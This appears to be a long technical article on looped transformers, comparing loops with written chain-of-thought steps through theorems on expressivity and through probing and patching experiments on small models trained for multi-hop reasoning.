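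One of the agents, Claude Code, eventually succeeded with his guidance, on a machine with 32 memory cells and values from −128 to 127. The task was difficult partly because an instruction changes only two of the 33 positions in the sequence, so a network that merely copied its input would get about 94 percent of positions right. The training therefore had to count errors at the changing positions 100 times as heavily. The resulting model, with 4.9 million weights, was correct on all of roughly 3,700 single steps that it had not trained on. It also correctly completed more than 99.5 percent of about 800 runs of programs such as integer division and square root, including one run of 61 steps, although it had never trained on a complete run.

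This is informal evidence from one author's blog, but it shows that training can produce a loop that executes one instruction per pass. However, every training example specified the output of a single loop, so the model was trained directly to match loops to steps. Huginn and Ouro learned from ordinary text, which contains no examples of what the third or fourth iteration should compute.

The theorem is still useful because it shows that looped transformers can carry out a chain of reasoning without writing intermediate results as text. If they could not, the question of whether trained models do so would already be settled. Sharing weights does not force every loop to do the same thing, because the same weights can do different work in each loop when the state records which loop it is.

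Under the theorem, reproducing a 1,000-token chain takes 1,000 loops and 1,000 dummy tokens. Ouro and Huginn run too few loops per token to match a long written chain one step per loop within a single forward pass.

### Trading written tokens for loops

Models such as Ouro-Thinking both loop and write out a chain of thought, so their reasoning could be split between the loops and the written steps. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a family of models that can move the same computation from one to the other.

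Zhou and Lu's models simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Suppose the machine runs for t steps and uses s cells. Zhou and Lu first translate it into a machine with several queues, which at each step removes the front symbol from every queue and adds one at the rear. A transformer can carry out each of these steps by writing a token or by running one iteration of its block.

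An earlier simulation by Qian Li and Yuyi Wang writes a token for every step of the queue machine. Zhou and Lu run L steps in L loops and write only the state that results from the last one. Relative to the unlooped simulation, this divides both the number of written tokens and the context window, the stretch of earlier positions that attention can reach, by L:

tokens: O(t · s^(1/q) / L), window: O(s / L).

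Here O(…) means "at most proportional to", and q is a whole number chosen in advance (k in the paper's notation). A larger q reduces the number of tokens but requires more attention heads. The number of loops may grow with the size of the problem, but no faster than s^(1/q). With 10,000 cells and q = 2, the limit is on the order of 100 loops. Ignoring constant factors, the unlooped model writes 100 tokens for each step of the Turing machine and looks back over 10,000 positions. A model with 100 loops writes one token per step and looks back over 100 positions.

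In a small example from the paper, the machine has one queue of length 7 and the transformer runs three loops per token. At every step, the machine needs the symbol it added six steps earlier. Each iteration can attend only to what the same iteration stored at earlier positions. Because six is a multiple of three, the symbol is always two positions back, in the same iteration's cache. One forward pass carries out steps 6, 7 and 8 and writes state 9, and the next carries out steps 9, 10 and 11 and writes state 12. States 7 and 8 never appear in the text. This alignment works only if every queue's length is one more than a multiple of the number of loops per token, and Zhou and Lu show how to choose lengths that meet this condition.

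The visible resources shrink, but the total number of block executions and the total amount of cached state stay the same. The cached state is now spread over L iterations at fewer positions. The weights don't grow with the input or with L, although they depend on which Turing machine the model simulates.

Other conditions limit what the result means for language models. The simulation starts with the input already stored in the cache of every iteration. Zhou and Lu's bounds exclude the computation needed to store it there, and they do not prove that reading a prompt in the usual way would store it. Attention must also select exactly one position, which ordinary softmax attention does only if the arithmetic rounds very small weights down to zero. The written tokens are machine states and don't resemble sentences.

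Zhou and Lu do not claim that training would produce such a model. They conjecture that training one could be difficult when L is large, because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on the steps between written tokens.

Ouro-1.4B does not seem to work this way. In Zhou and Lu's construction, each iteration depends on its own cache, and nearly every step would read the wrong symbol if all iterations had to use the final iteration's cache. When Zhu and colleagues made that substitution in Ouro during generation, its accuracy on GSM8K barely changed.

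## Why one loop can do the work of many written steps

In the construction that reproduces written steps, each loop keeps one new token and discards everything else it computes. Saunshi and colleagues also proved that looped transformers can solve some problems in far fewer loops than a written solution has steps. These faster methods work at many positions at once, and many of their intermediate values never appear in a step-by-step solution.

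### Composing eight permutations in three loops

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects, such as five cups on a table. Applying one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The permutations of the same objects form a group, which is a set of operations where any two combine into another operation in the set, an identity e changes nothing, and every operation can be undone. In the group composition task, a model receives n elements g_1, …, g_n and must output the product g_1 ∘ g_2 ∘ … ∘ g_n, where ∘ means "followed by".

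A person would probably work from left to right. For eight permutations, that means writing the product of the first two, then of the first three, and so on, for seven steps in all. But the brackets can go anywhere as long as the order stays the same:

((g_1 ∘ g_2) ∘ (g_3 ∘ g_4)) ∘ ((g_5 ∘ g_6) ∘ (g_7 ∘ g_8)).

This version also takes seven compositions, but the four innermost ones don't depend on each other, so a network can do them at the same time. The same goes for the next two.

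Saunshi and colleagues' theorem states that, for any finite group and any n, a single layer can compute the product in ⌈log_2 n⌉ loops (log_2 n, rounded up). Eight elements take three loops, and 1,000 elements take ten. If s_i is the element stored at position i, each loop performs the update

new s_i = s_(2i−n−1) ∘ s_(2i−n),

where any index below 0 counts as 0, and position 0 always holds the identity. With n = 8, position 8 combines the contents of positions 7 and 8, position 7 combines those of 5 and 6, and so on. The products pack together at the right-hand end. In the table, 1–4 stands for g_1 ∘ g_2 ∘ g_3 ∘ g_4, and bold marks the products that the left-to-right chain would also write.

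| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After loop 1 | e | e | e | e | **1–2** | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
| After loop 2 | e | e | e | e | e | e | **1–4** | 5–8 |
| After loop 3 | e | e | e | e | e | e | e | **1–8** |

Two attention heads fetch the two factors, and the feed-forward network then looks up their product in a multiplication table. The table needs one unit for every possible pair of elements. There are 120 permutations of five objects, so their table takes 14,400 units.

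A related method, the parallel prefix sum, keeps every position in use. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, trace it to Hillis and Steele (1986) and note that Liu and colleagues had already adapted it to transformers. In loop t, each position combines its own value with the one stored 2^(t−1) places to its left. After loop t, each position holds the product of up to 2^t elements ending at that position. Here, bold marks each product from the written chain when it first appears.

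| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After loop 1 | 1 | **1–2** | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After loop 2 | 1 | 1–2 | **1–3** | **1–4** | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After loop 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | **1–5** | **1–6** | **1–7** | **1–8** |

In both versions, the last position holds 7–8, then 5–8, then 1–8. Of these, only 1–8 appears in the left-to-right chain. The chain's other products appear at other positions in the second table, with one after the first loop, two more after the second, and the rest after the third. The first table never contains 1–3, 1–5, 1–6 or 1–7.

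Step alignment fails because seven written steps cannot match three loops one to one. Strict ordering also fails because 1–3 and 1–4 become readable in the same loop. But both networks compute identifiable subresults and use them to reach the answer.

The second table also shows that a probe can find subresults that don't affect the answer. The final value at position 8 depends on 1–2 and 1–4, but not on 1–3, 1–5, 1–6 or 1–7. If the model has to output only the full product, those four values are idle, like the unused 6 in the idle-6 network, because they don't affect the output. The products 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 5–8 do affect the answer, although none of them occurs in the chain. An experimenter who probed only for the values in the written solution would find four idle values and miss four of the six intermediate products that the answer depends on.

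The loops would better match a different written solution, one that gives the four pair products first, then the two products of four, then the answer. The three loops would then correspond to four, two and one written steps, respectively. Whether a loop's subresults match a chain's depends partly on which of several valid chains the experimenter compares it with.

### A calculation that skips the 7

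Doubling also works when the steps are operations on a number. For example, a left-to-right chain solves ((2*3)+1)*2 by writing 6, 7 and 14. A network could instead start with four items: the number 2 and the operations "times 3", "plus 1" and "times 2". In the first loop, it combines the first two items into 6 and, in parallel, the last two into a single rule, x → 2x + 2. In the second loop, it applies that rule to 6 and gets 14.

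This network never computes the 7, so a probe or lens could find it only by doing the arithmetic itself. The network does encode the rule 2x + 2, but no single token in the vocabulary represents that rule, so a lens would have trouble showing it. Patching would still show that the network uses the 6, because replacing it with 4 would change the answer to 10, the correct value of ((2*2)+1)*2.

The same trick applies to any process with a fixed number of possible states, because each input symbol acts as a function from states to states, and functions can be combined in any grouping. A set of strings that such a process can recognise is called a regular language. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a repeated block of eight layers, followed by nine layers that run once, can recognise any regular language if the number of loops grows with log n.

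Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights at every input length n, whereas the position numbers stored in Saunshi and colleagues' model depend on n. Merrill and Sabharwal also had to make each loop erase its temporary values, because values left in the hidden state could interfere with the next loop.

### Thirty-two hops in six loops

In the p-hop induction task, a model must make p hops through a string of letters, starting from the last letter. Each hop goes from the current letter to the letter just after its most recent earlier occurrence. The answer is the letter reached after p hops.

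In the string d c d b c a b d a, the last letter, a, also occurs at position 6, so the first hop leads to the b at position 7. The previous b is at position 4, so the second hop leads to the c at position 5. The third hop leads to the d at position 3 and the fourth to the c at position 2. The whole path is 9 → 7 → 5 → 3 → 2, and the answer for p = 4 is c.

Every position first stores the destination of its own single hop. Position 9 stores 7, position 7 stores 5, position 5 stores 3 and position 3 stores 2. Each position then doubles its distance by replacing its destination with whatever that destination stores. Position 9 gets 5 from position 7, while position 5 gets 2 from position 3. After another round, position 9 gets 2 from position 5 and has made four hops without ever storing 3.

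Saunshi and colleagues adapted a construction by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky to prove that one layer can solve p-hop induction in ⌊log_2 p⌋ + 2 loops, where the brackets mean rounding down. The layer needs at most three attention heads and numerical precision that grows with log n. For 32 hops, the formula gives seven loops.

They also trained small models on strings of 256 letters from an alphabet of four. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

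| Model | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, applied once | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| One layer, looped 6 times | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Three separate layers, applied once | 97.2 | 73.0 |
| Three layers, looped twice | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Six separate layers, applied once | 99.9 | 99.6 |

The single looped layer must have combined results computed in parallel at other positions, because six passes are too few to follow 32 hops one after another. Each hop is a lookup whose target depends on the result of the previous hop. A layer computes its attention weights from the states that enter it, so the result of one lookup can't determine the target of the next until the following pass. The models had eight attention heads, but these run in parallel, so six passes allow at most six successive lookups.

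Accuracy alone does not show which method a model uses. Saunshi and colleagues didn't probe these models for intermediate positions, and a model that needs six loops cannot be following a seven-loop construction exactly. The models also seem able to guess some answers without tracing the path. One layer applied once can follow at most one hop, yet it reached 49 percent accuracy, while random guessing among four letters would give about 25 percent.

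Their addition results are weaker evidence of doubling. The single layer that reached 99.6 percent on sums of 32 numbers ran for 12 loops, which is too few for 31 successive additions. Without loops, two separate layers reached 38.8 percent and three reached 60.7 percent, so depth helped. But one attention layer can average the values at many positions at once, and multiplying that average by the number of values gives their sum. A model could compute the sum this way and use its loops for something else, such as carrying digits. The reported accuracies also come from the best of three training runs.

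### Depth for loops, size for chains

The number of steps that parallel work can save depends on which of a problem's operations need the results of others. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* represents a problem as a graph with one node for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation uses another's result. The graph's size is its number of nodes, and its depth is the number of arrows on the longest path from an input to an output.

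Xu and Sato proved that a chain of thought can evaluate such a graph in a number of steps proportional to its size, writing one result at a time. A looped transformer can do it in a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth, because each loop can process all the operations whose inputs are ready. For the eight permutations, the bracketed and left-to-right versions both need seven operations. The bracketed version has a depth of three, but the left-to-right version has a depth of seven, so a looped transformer that followed it would save no steps.

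The looped model must be wider to achieve this speed because it has to hold many results at once, and in the proof its number of weights grows with the size of the graph. A model that writes out the chain needs only enough weights to carry out one operation at a time. The proof also assumes that the graph grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length and that a modest feed-forward network can compute each operation.

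Xu and Sato trained both kinds of model on four tasks with a parallel structure. The first three columns of results show percent accuracy for looped models, and the last three show it for models that write their steps.

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group composition | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
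| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Graph connectivity is the task of deciding whether a path leads from one node to another, and edit distance is the least editing needed to turn one string into another. The looped models reached comparable accuracy with fewer loops than the other models needed written steps, although 64 written steps gave the best results on both edit distance and connectivity. The training also differed, since the written-step models learned from worked solutions while the looped models had a curriculum on some of the tasks.

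The group composition problems had 64 elements, so doubling would take exactly log_2 64 = 6 loops. The jump from 0.8 to 100 percent fits that prediction, but other methods could produce it too. If even one random element is missing from the product, the rest don't narrow down the answer, so any method would score at chance until it had covered the whole list. Training does not always lead to doubling. The models Zhang and colleagues trained on running products advanced by a steady one or two elements per loop.

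Written chains can also skip steps. Xu and Sato's models solved the same problems in 32 written steps, half the number of elements. To shorten the chains, Xu and Sato either kept only some of the steps in the full solution or gradually taught the model to do steps internally.

Counting rounds ignores how much computation each round takes. Six loops over 64 positions make 384 position updates, whereas a cached chain of 32 tokens makes about 95. Xu and Sato defend the comparison by arguing that a loop over the whole sequence takes about as long as a written step, because generating tokens one by one leaves much of the hardware idle while it fetches stored keys and values.

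### What a few loops can compute

Complexity theory gives these comparisons a general form by treating a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which turns some yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates that have to wait for one another. Three families of problems are relevant here, and all of them allow only polynomially many gates:

- NC^k contains problems that circuits with a depth of about (log n)^k can solve when each gate takes a limited number of inputs.
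- AC^k allows AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.
- TC^k also allows gates that report whether most of their inputs are true.

For an input of 1,000 symbols, log_2 n is about 10, so the depth is in the tens for k = 1 and in the hundreds for k = 2, depending on constant factors. TC^0 circuits have a fixed depth at every input length, and an ordinary transformer without a chain of thought cannot solve problems outside TC^0.

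Xu and Sato proved that transformers looped about (log n)^k times solve exactly the problems in AC^k if the precision of their numbers is fixed, and exactly those in TC^k if the precision grows with log n. With the growing precision, a transformer that writes out the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). So if TC^k is larger than TC^(k−1), which most researchers believe but nobody has proved, looping solves some problems that the same number of written steps cannot.

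Xu and Sato's earlier paper, *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), explains why a few written steps add so little. If each token is one of two symbols, ten tokens allow only 1,024 chains. A shallow circuit can examine all of them in parallel and pick out the one the model would have written. A hidden state made of many numbers has far too many possible values to examine this way.

A loop can finish in fewer rounds than a written chain, but it doesn't make more problems solvable, because a chain with polynomially many tokens can evaluate any polynomial-size circuit. Xu and Sato also allow a different model, with a different width, for each input length, which is a generous assumption.

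Merrill and Sabharwal reach a similar conclusion using the same weights for every input length n. They show that log n loops are enough to recognise regular languages and solve graph connectivity. Under standard conjectures, the number of written steps would have to grow faster than log n, and a model that relied on width alone would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n. Their proof slightly idealises attention by having each head attend only to the positions with the highest score, and it needs numbers with about log n bits of precision. When they trained transformers on regular languages, the depth needed also grew with log n.

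Real models run a limited number of loops, but a fixed depth can still handle large graphs because the depth needed grows only logarithmically with graph size. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that, with suitable weights, a 32-layer transformer could solve connectivity for graphs with up to 128 nodes, and an 80-layer one for graphs with up to 2.1 billion. Ouro-1.4B runs 96 layers in its four loops, or 24 per loop. Each loop would have room for several rounds of doubling, so even if a pretrained model used this method, it might not double exactly once per loop.

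### Blank tokens as working space

Parallel methods need positions to store their results, and a short prompt may not have enough. Padding adds more by appending blank tokens to the prompt. In the proof about written steps, each loop filled one blank token, but a model can also use blank tokens all at once.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal use each blank token to check a separate case. Testing a condition on every pair of positions in a 100-token prompt uses 10,000 blanks, one per pair, and attention then collects the results. They prove that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blanks solve exactly the problems in TC^0, and that looping such a model about (log n)^d times, where n is the prompt length, extends this to exactly TC^d. Padding makes the computation wider and looping makes it deeper, both without adding weights.

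These results depend on numerical precision more than on most design details. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that padded models stay within AC^d if their precision is fixed but reach TC^d if it grows.

The savings from parallel loops also have a limit. The classes for all values of d together make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions lie outside NC. If so, no regrouping would reduce the work for those problems to a few loops, however many blank tokens the model had.

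### What chains gain from random choices

A written chain can make random choices along the way, which helps with some counting problems. One such problem is counting how many ways of setting the letters to true or false satisfy a condition such as "A and B, or C and not D, or …". Trying every setting takes time that grows exponentially with the number of letters. A randomised method can quickly estimate the count by sampling settings, and with high probability the estimate is within any chosen percentage of the true count. No known deterministic method has the same guarantee.

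A model that writes its reasoning can run the randomised method, because each sampled token acts as a coin toss whose result stays in the context. The looped models in Xu and Sato's analysis are deterministic until they output a token. The proof concerns problems where fixing the first part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. If a randomised method can efficiently estimate the number of solutions to some such problem and no deterministic method can, then a chain of thought with polynomially many steps can estimate that number, but a looped model with polynomially many loops cannot.

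Random sampling raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model has to colour a graph so that neighbouring nodes differ, with every valid colouring equally likely. If it colours one node at a time, it has to pick each colour with probability proportional to the number of valid colourings that choice leaves, so it needs good estimates of those numbers. In Xu and Sato's experiments, the model that wrote out its steps sampled colourings more evenly than the looped model, which favoured a smaller set.

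The chain's advantage here comes from randomness rather than language. The proof would not cover a looped model that received fresh random numbers in every iteration. Huginn's random starting state probably provides little of this benefit, because the loop is meant to settle on the same result from any starting state. Ouro-Thinking can combine parallel work in its loops with random sampling of its written tokens.

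## Small models trained on multi-hop questions

The proofs don't establish how a trained looped transformer answers a multi-hop question, in which each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. The model could do the lookups one at a time, combine them in parallel or recall a memorised answer. Researchers have tested this on small models trained to answer such questions. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a person first finds John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. John Lennon is the intermediate result, called the bridge entity. The researchers construct the questions themselves, so they know every bridge entity and can look for it inside the model.

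### Chains of memorised facts

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped models from scratch on invented facts. Each fact connects two entities by a relation, and every entity and relation has its own token. A k-hop question gives a starting entity and k relations:

e_0, r_1, r_2, …, r_k.

The fact about e_0 and r_1 leads to e_1, the fact about e_1 and r_2 leads to e_2, and so on up to the answer, e_k. The prompt contains none of these facts, so the models have to store them in their weights. The models loop a block of four layers, with no prelude or coda, and receive the prompt only at the start. They are trained only on the prediction of e_k, not directly to represent bridge entities or to do so in a particular loop.

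The first experiment used 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The models saw every fact on its own, but Kohli and colleagues kept 5 percent of the facts out of all two-hop training questions. They then asked two-hop questions made entirely from those facts. A model that applied its four layers once failed completely, and so did an untied eight-layer model, however long it trained. The looped models learned to answer such questions, after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops and 2,000 with four. (In a similar test, *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that a two-loop model remained far from perfect on unfamiliar combinations.)

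Weight sharing helps here because it makes each fact available at every depth. An untied model can store the fact about John Lennon's spouse in its early layers and use it to answer a single-fact question. On a two-hop question, though, it may identify John Lennon only in a middle layer, after the layers that store the fact have already run. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar failure in ordinary transformers, whose lower layers form the bridge entity correctly while the upper layers have not learned to reason from it. A looped model can retrieve the fact in the next loop, when the layers that store it run again.

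The same training run also produced two of the imagined networks in turn. Early on, the model answered its training questions correctly, although a logit lens could not reliably find the bridge entity, as in the recall network. Much later, the bridge entity became readable at the position of the first relation, and correct answers to new questions appeared at greater depth. Finally, the model learned to answer questions built from the withheld facts. Kohli and colleagues then corrupted the start of a question and restored the original state at the first relation's position, one layer at a time. Restoring any layer of the first loop helped recover the answer, so later computation depended on that loop's result.

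### Longer chains and more loops

With only two hops and two loops, it is hard to tell whether a model does one hop per loop or follows another schedule. Kohli and colleagues' second experiment used much longer chains over 200 entities and ten relations. They had to rebuild the dataset because models trained on up to 40 hops appeared to solve 80-hop chains in the first version. When they replaced hidden states one by one in a 60-hop question, the large effects came from states near the last few relations.

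The models had found a shortcut that let them ignore the start of the chain. If several entities share a successor, paths from different starting points merge, and a long series of relations can lead to the same few entities from anywhere. In the rebuilt dataset, each relation is a permutation of the 200 entities, so two different starting points never lead to the same answer under the same relations, and the shortcut no longer works.

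Training began with single facts and two-hop questions. It added another hop each time the model passed 95 percent accuracy on unseen questions of the current length, and stopped when the model could no longer reach that accuracy. A model with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one with eight loops learned up to 16. A third model, trained with a random number of loops between two and eight for each batch, reached 22.

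Running extra loops after training extended the range further, to 17 hops for the six-loop model and 24 for the eight-loop model. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not benefit. Too many extra loops lowered accuracy, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. Their results also depended on initial weights that made the block leave its input unchanged. With ordinary random initial weights, five runs of a five-loop model varied widely, and only one both solved harder questions with extra loops and stayed accurate as the number of loops grew.

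A model that works through its hops should need more loops for a longer chain, but accuracy alone cannot reveal the intermediate entities.

### Bridge entities in chain order

Massoli and colleagues looked for those entities in two models that Kohli and colleagues had released: the fixed-loop model, which was trained with six loops, and the variable-loop model that had learned 22 hops. They ran each model for ten loops and saved the hidden states after every layer. They fitted a separate linear probe for each loop, layer and hop to predict that hop's bridge entity. Some probes used the hidden states from all positions in the chain together, and others used one position at a time.

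In both models, the bridge entities became readable to the probes in chain order as depth increased. The probes are unlikely to have done the lookups themselves, because a probe that could work out the fifth entity from the question should also have succeeded in the first loop, when the question was already available.

In the fixed-loop model, earlier entities stayed readable after later ones appeared, much as earlier steps do in a written chain of thought. The variable-loop model solved longer chains even though its earlier entities faded, so a model does not seem to need a readable record of the whole path to follow it.

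The probes that read one position at a time found each bridge entity at the position of the relation that produces it. For example, e_3 appears at r_3. This resembles the hidden scratchpad in the proof about written steps, where each loop fills one more position. Here, however, the positions are already part of the question, and one loop can fill several.

It also explains a result that could look like evidence against stepwise reasoning. Massoli and colleagues stopped the loop early and applied the model's output layer at the answer position. The output layer almost never returned the start entity or any bridge entity except the last (at most 6.7 percent of chains in any model and loop). The last bridge entity appeared there in up to 42.5 percent of six-hop chains in one variable-loop model. Looking only at the answer position would therefore miss most of the chain.

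### How many hops a loop covers

The fixed-loop model first reached 80 percent accuracy on six-hop questions at loop 4 and on 12-hop questions at loop 6. The variable-loop model reached the same accuracy at loops 2 and 5, respectively. Each loop therefore covered 1.5 to 3 hops on average.

These figures are also evidence against the doubling methods. The variable-loop model solved six hops after two loops. If its reach had doubled with each loop, it would have solved 48 after five, but it had only just reached 12. The growth looks closer to a steady number of hops per loop, and models trained with variable loops reached 25 hops at loop 10.

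The released models differ in the chains they trained on as well as in their loop schedules, so the variable-loop model's faster start may not be due to varying the number of loops in training. To test whether this variation makes a model reach its answers sooner, Massoli and colleagues trained three new models under each schedule and compared them when they had all learned 13 hops.

Most of the speed advantage disappeared. On chains of two to six hops, the variable-loop models reached 80 percent accuracy at the same loop as the fixed-loop models or one loop earlier. On 11 to 13 hops, they were up to one loop later, and all three needed seven loops for 13 hops, compared with six for the fixed-loop models. After further training on chains of up to 19 hops, the same variable-loop models were never slower than the fixed-loop models on chains of up to 13 hops, and were sometimes one loop faster.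 Longer chains or more training time, which increased together, therefore explain the speed better than the variable schedule does.

Zhang and colleagues measured more directly how training affects the number of elements a model processes per loop, using their models that compute running products of permutations. Models advanced about half an element per loop when training allowed two loops per element, and about four elements per loop when it allowed one loop for every four elements. Across 23 models, speed rose almost exactly in proportion to the speed that training required. In these experiments, a loop has no natural step size, although a small block eventually reaches a limit on how far it can advance per loop.

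A looped transformer can advance a different number of steps per loop using the same weights. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a model to follow eight links through a graph in eight loops, with feedback only on the final node. Its intermediate outputs advanced mainly one node per loop on some walks and two on others. They then took a similar model trained with six loops, froze its weights and inserted a trained linear map before one additional loop. One map made that loop advance one node in 99.6 percent of cases, and another made it advance two in 98.2 percent. The maps worked on each position separately and could not gather information from the graph, so the frozen block must have done the lookups, and the state it received determined how many nodes it advanced.

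### Changing a bridge entity in mid-chain

The fixed-loop model may not use the entities that can be read from it, just as the idle-6 network does not use its 6. Massoli and colleagues tested this by patching the model during six-loop runs on ten-hop questions.

Each test needs a base question, which the model will finish, and a donor question, which supplies the patch. The two questions start from different entities but share the relations that remain after the patched hop. Suppose the base chain has reached entity A after three hops, the donor chain has reached entity B, and the experimenters replace A with B at the position of r_3. If the model continues from the entity stored there, the later bridge entities and the answer should be those that follow from B.

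The patch must be timed correctly because the model may already have moved past an entity. Massoli and colleagues therefore followed each question's chain from the start for as long as the probes identified every bridge entity correctly and with high confidence. The last entity in that run was the question's frontier. At each loop, they patched only pairs in which both questions had reached the most common frontier for that loop.

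The state at each position has 768 dimensions, and the probes for the 200 entities use 199 directions within it. The main patch transferred only the difference between donor and base along those directions and left the rest of the state unchanged. For comparison, a random patch changed 199 random directions by the same total amount.

The table gives the percentage of final answers that followed the donor's entity.

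| Patch at the start of | Hops completed (frontier) | Whole state | Entity directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 2 | 1 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 15.7 |
| Loop 3 | 3 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 18.8 |
| Loop 4 | 5 (6 in one of three samples) | 84.3 | 79.1 | 9.9 |
| Loop 5 | 8 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 20.8 |

The entity directions make up about a quarter of the state, but replacing them alone has nearly the same effect as replacing the whole state. The random patches do better than chance, perhaps because 199 random directions out of 768 inevitably overlap with the entity directions. Massoli and colleagues leave the first loop out of the comparison because the random patch was too effective there.

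Another test measured how far a patch made at loops 2 to 4 travelled in one further loop. The probes ranked the next two entities on the donor's path as most likely in 81 to 98 percent of cases. They ranked the third entity as most likely in 31 to 71 percent, and the patch had almost no effect on the fourth. One pass through four layers can thus carry a change two or three hops along the chain, matching the number of hops the frontier usually advances per loop.

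The donor and base questions share their remaining relations, so a patch that already carried the donor's final answer would also produce the expected result. But after patches at loops 1 to 4, the model's output layer gave the donor's answer in at most 0.4 percent of cases before loop 5, and in 77 to 98 percent at loop 5. The model therefore seems to have computed the answer after the patch. Patches built from a general representation of the target entity worked about as well as those taken from one donor's state. A stronger test would use donors with different remaining relations, so that the expected answer belonged to neither question.

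In the same-entity control, the donor reaches the same entity as the base chain from a different start and through different relations, so the patch should not change the answer. Patching the entity directions kept the original answer in 99.57 to 99.87 percent of cases at loops 2 to 5, and patching the whole state kept it in 98.33 to 99.52 percent. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* had linked successful two-hop reasoning to entity representations that stay consistent across contexts, and this result extends the idea to ten hops. But the donor also has the same final answer, so this control alone cannot rule out that the patch copies the answer.

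All of these patches come from one trained model. The three samples behind the table used different questions and donors but the same weights. Massoli and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on the variable-loop model.

### Walking through a graph in the prompt

Sesodia and colleagues ran a related experiment with facts that the model reads in its prompt rather than remembers. Each prompt listed the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and asked which node lies H hops from a given start. As in the other experiments, the models were not trained to predict the intermediate nodes. The models were only 256 dimensions wide, and most configurations had five training runs.

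A 4⊗8 model learned the task in all five runs. An untied 32-layer model trained the same way never did, but it succeeded in four of five runs at a lower learning rate. Both models could represent a solution, but looping made it easier to find across training settings.

On four-hop questions, probes could read the three intermediate nodes and the answer in one looped 4⊗8 model after layers 8, 11, 15 and 16 of its 32, respectively. In a successful untied model, they could read none of the four before layer 26, but all of them by layer 30. An untied model may therefore also show intermediate results in order, but only within its last few layers.

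To see how the number of loops affected the pace, Sesodia and colleagues compared three looped models with the same effective depth on eight-hop questions. They examined only runs with at least 95 percent accuracy.

| Model | Loops available | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|
| 2⊗16 | 16 | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finished by loop 12 |
| 4⊗8 | 8 | Roughly one hop per loop overall, though the first took about two loops and a later loop made two |
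| 8⊗4 | 4 | Several hops in some loops |

The 4⊗8 model comes closest to the common view that each loop performs one reasoning step. In one run, stopping the model after loop t and applying its output layer gave the node at hop t, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. But for each of the three loop budgets, the output layer gave the nodes of the walk in order in only one run. In the other runs, it mostly gave just the final answer, and only probing could recover the intermediate nodes.

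In the third 2⊗16 run, the model answered 99 percent of eight-hop questions correctly, yet the probes never detected hops 2 to 7 at the required threshold. Success therefore does not necessarily require a readable chain. The model may have encoded those hops in a way that a linear probe could not read, or found the answer by another route.

Sesodia and colleagues also copied states from a donor question about the same cycle with a different start. In two of the three 4⊗8 runs they featured, every answer followed the donor once the patch came after the second loop. In the third run, this happened only when the patch came after the sixth loop. Because the patch replaced whole states, the result shows that those states affect the answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the readable node within them.

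A harder version used a donor with a different cycle. If the state held only the current node and the number of hops left, the model should take the donor's node and follow the links in its own prompt to a predictable node. This happened more often than chance in only one of five 4⊗8 runs, and in at most 19 percent of cases in that run. Evidently, either the copied states contained something tied to the donor's graph or the model could not combine them with the new graph. Massoli and colleagues have stronger evidence for causal use because they patch the entity specifically and trace the change through the hops that follow.

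### Steps, loops and layers

In these experiments, ordered subresults has the broadest support of the five possible meanings of "correspond". It holds in both released models and in most of the runs that Sesodia and colleagues examined. Causal use has strong support in the fixed-loop model and weaker support elsewhere. The same-output claim holds in a limited sense, since a model that answers correctly agrees with any correct written solution. However, none of the experiments includes a second model that writes its steps. The same-chain claim is untested because these models write only answers.

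Step alignment in its usual form, where each loop performs one step, fails. In Massoli and colleagues' results, the frontier was at one hop after the first loop and usually at three, five and eight hops after the next three, so successive loops typically added one, two, two and three hops. Allowing a different number of hops for each loop would not fully fix the claim, because the same model was at different points in different chains after the same number of loops. At the start of loop 4, only 51 percent of the ten-hop test questions had reached the most common frontier. In any case, separate probes for each depth could not have established step alignment.

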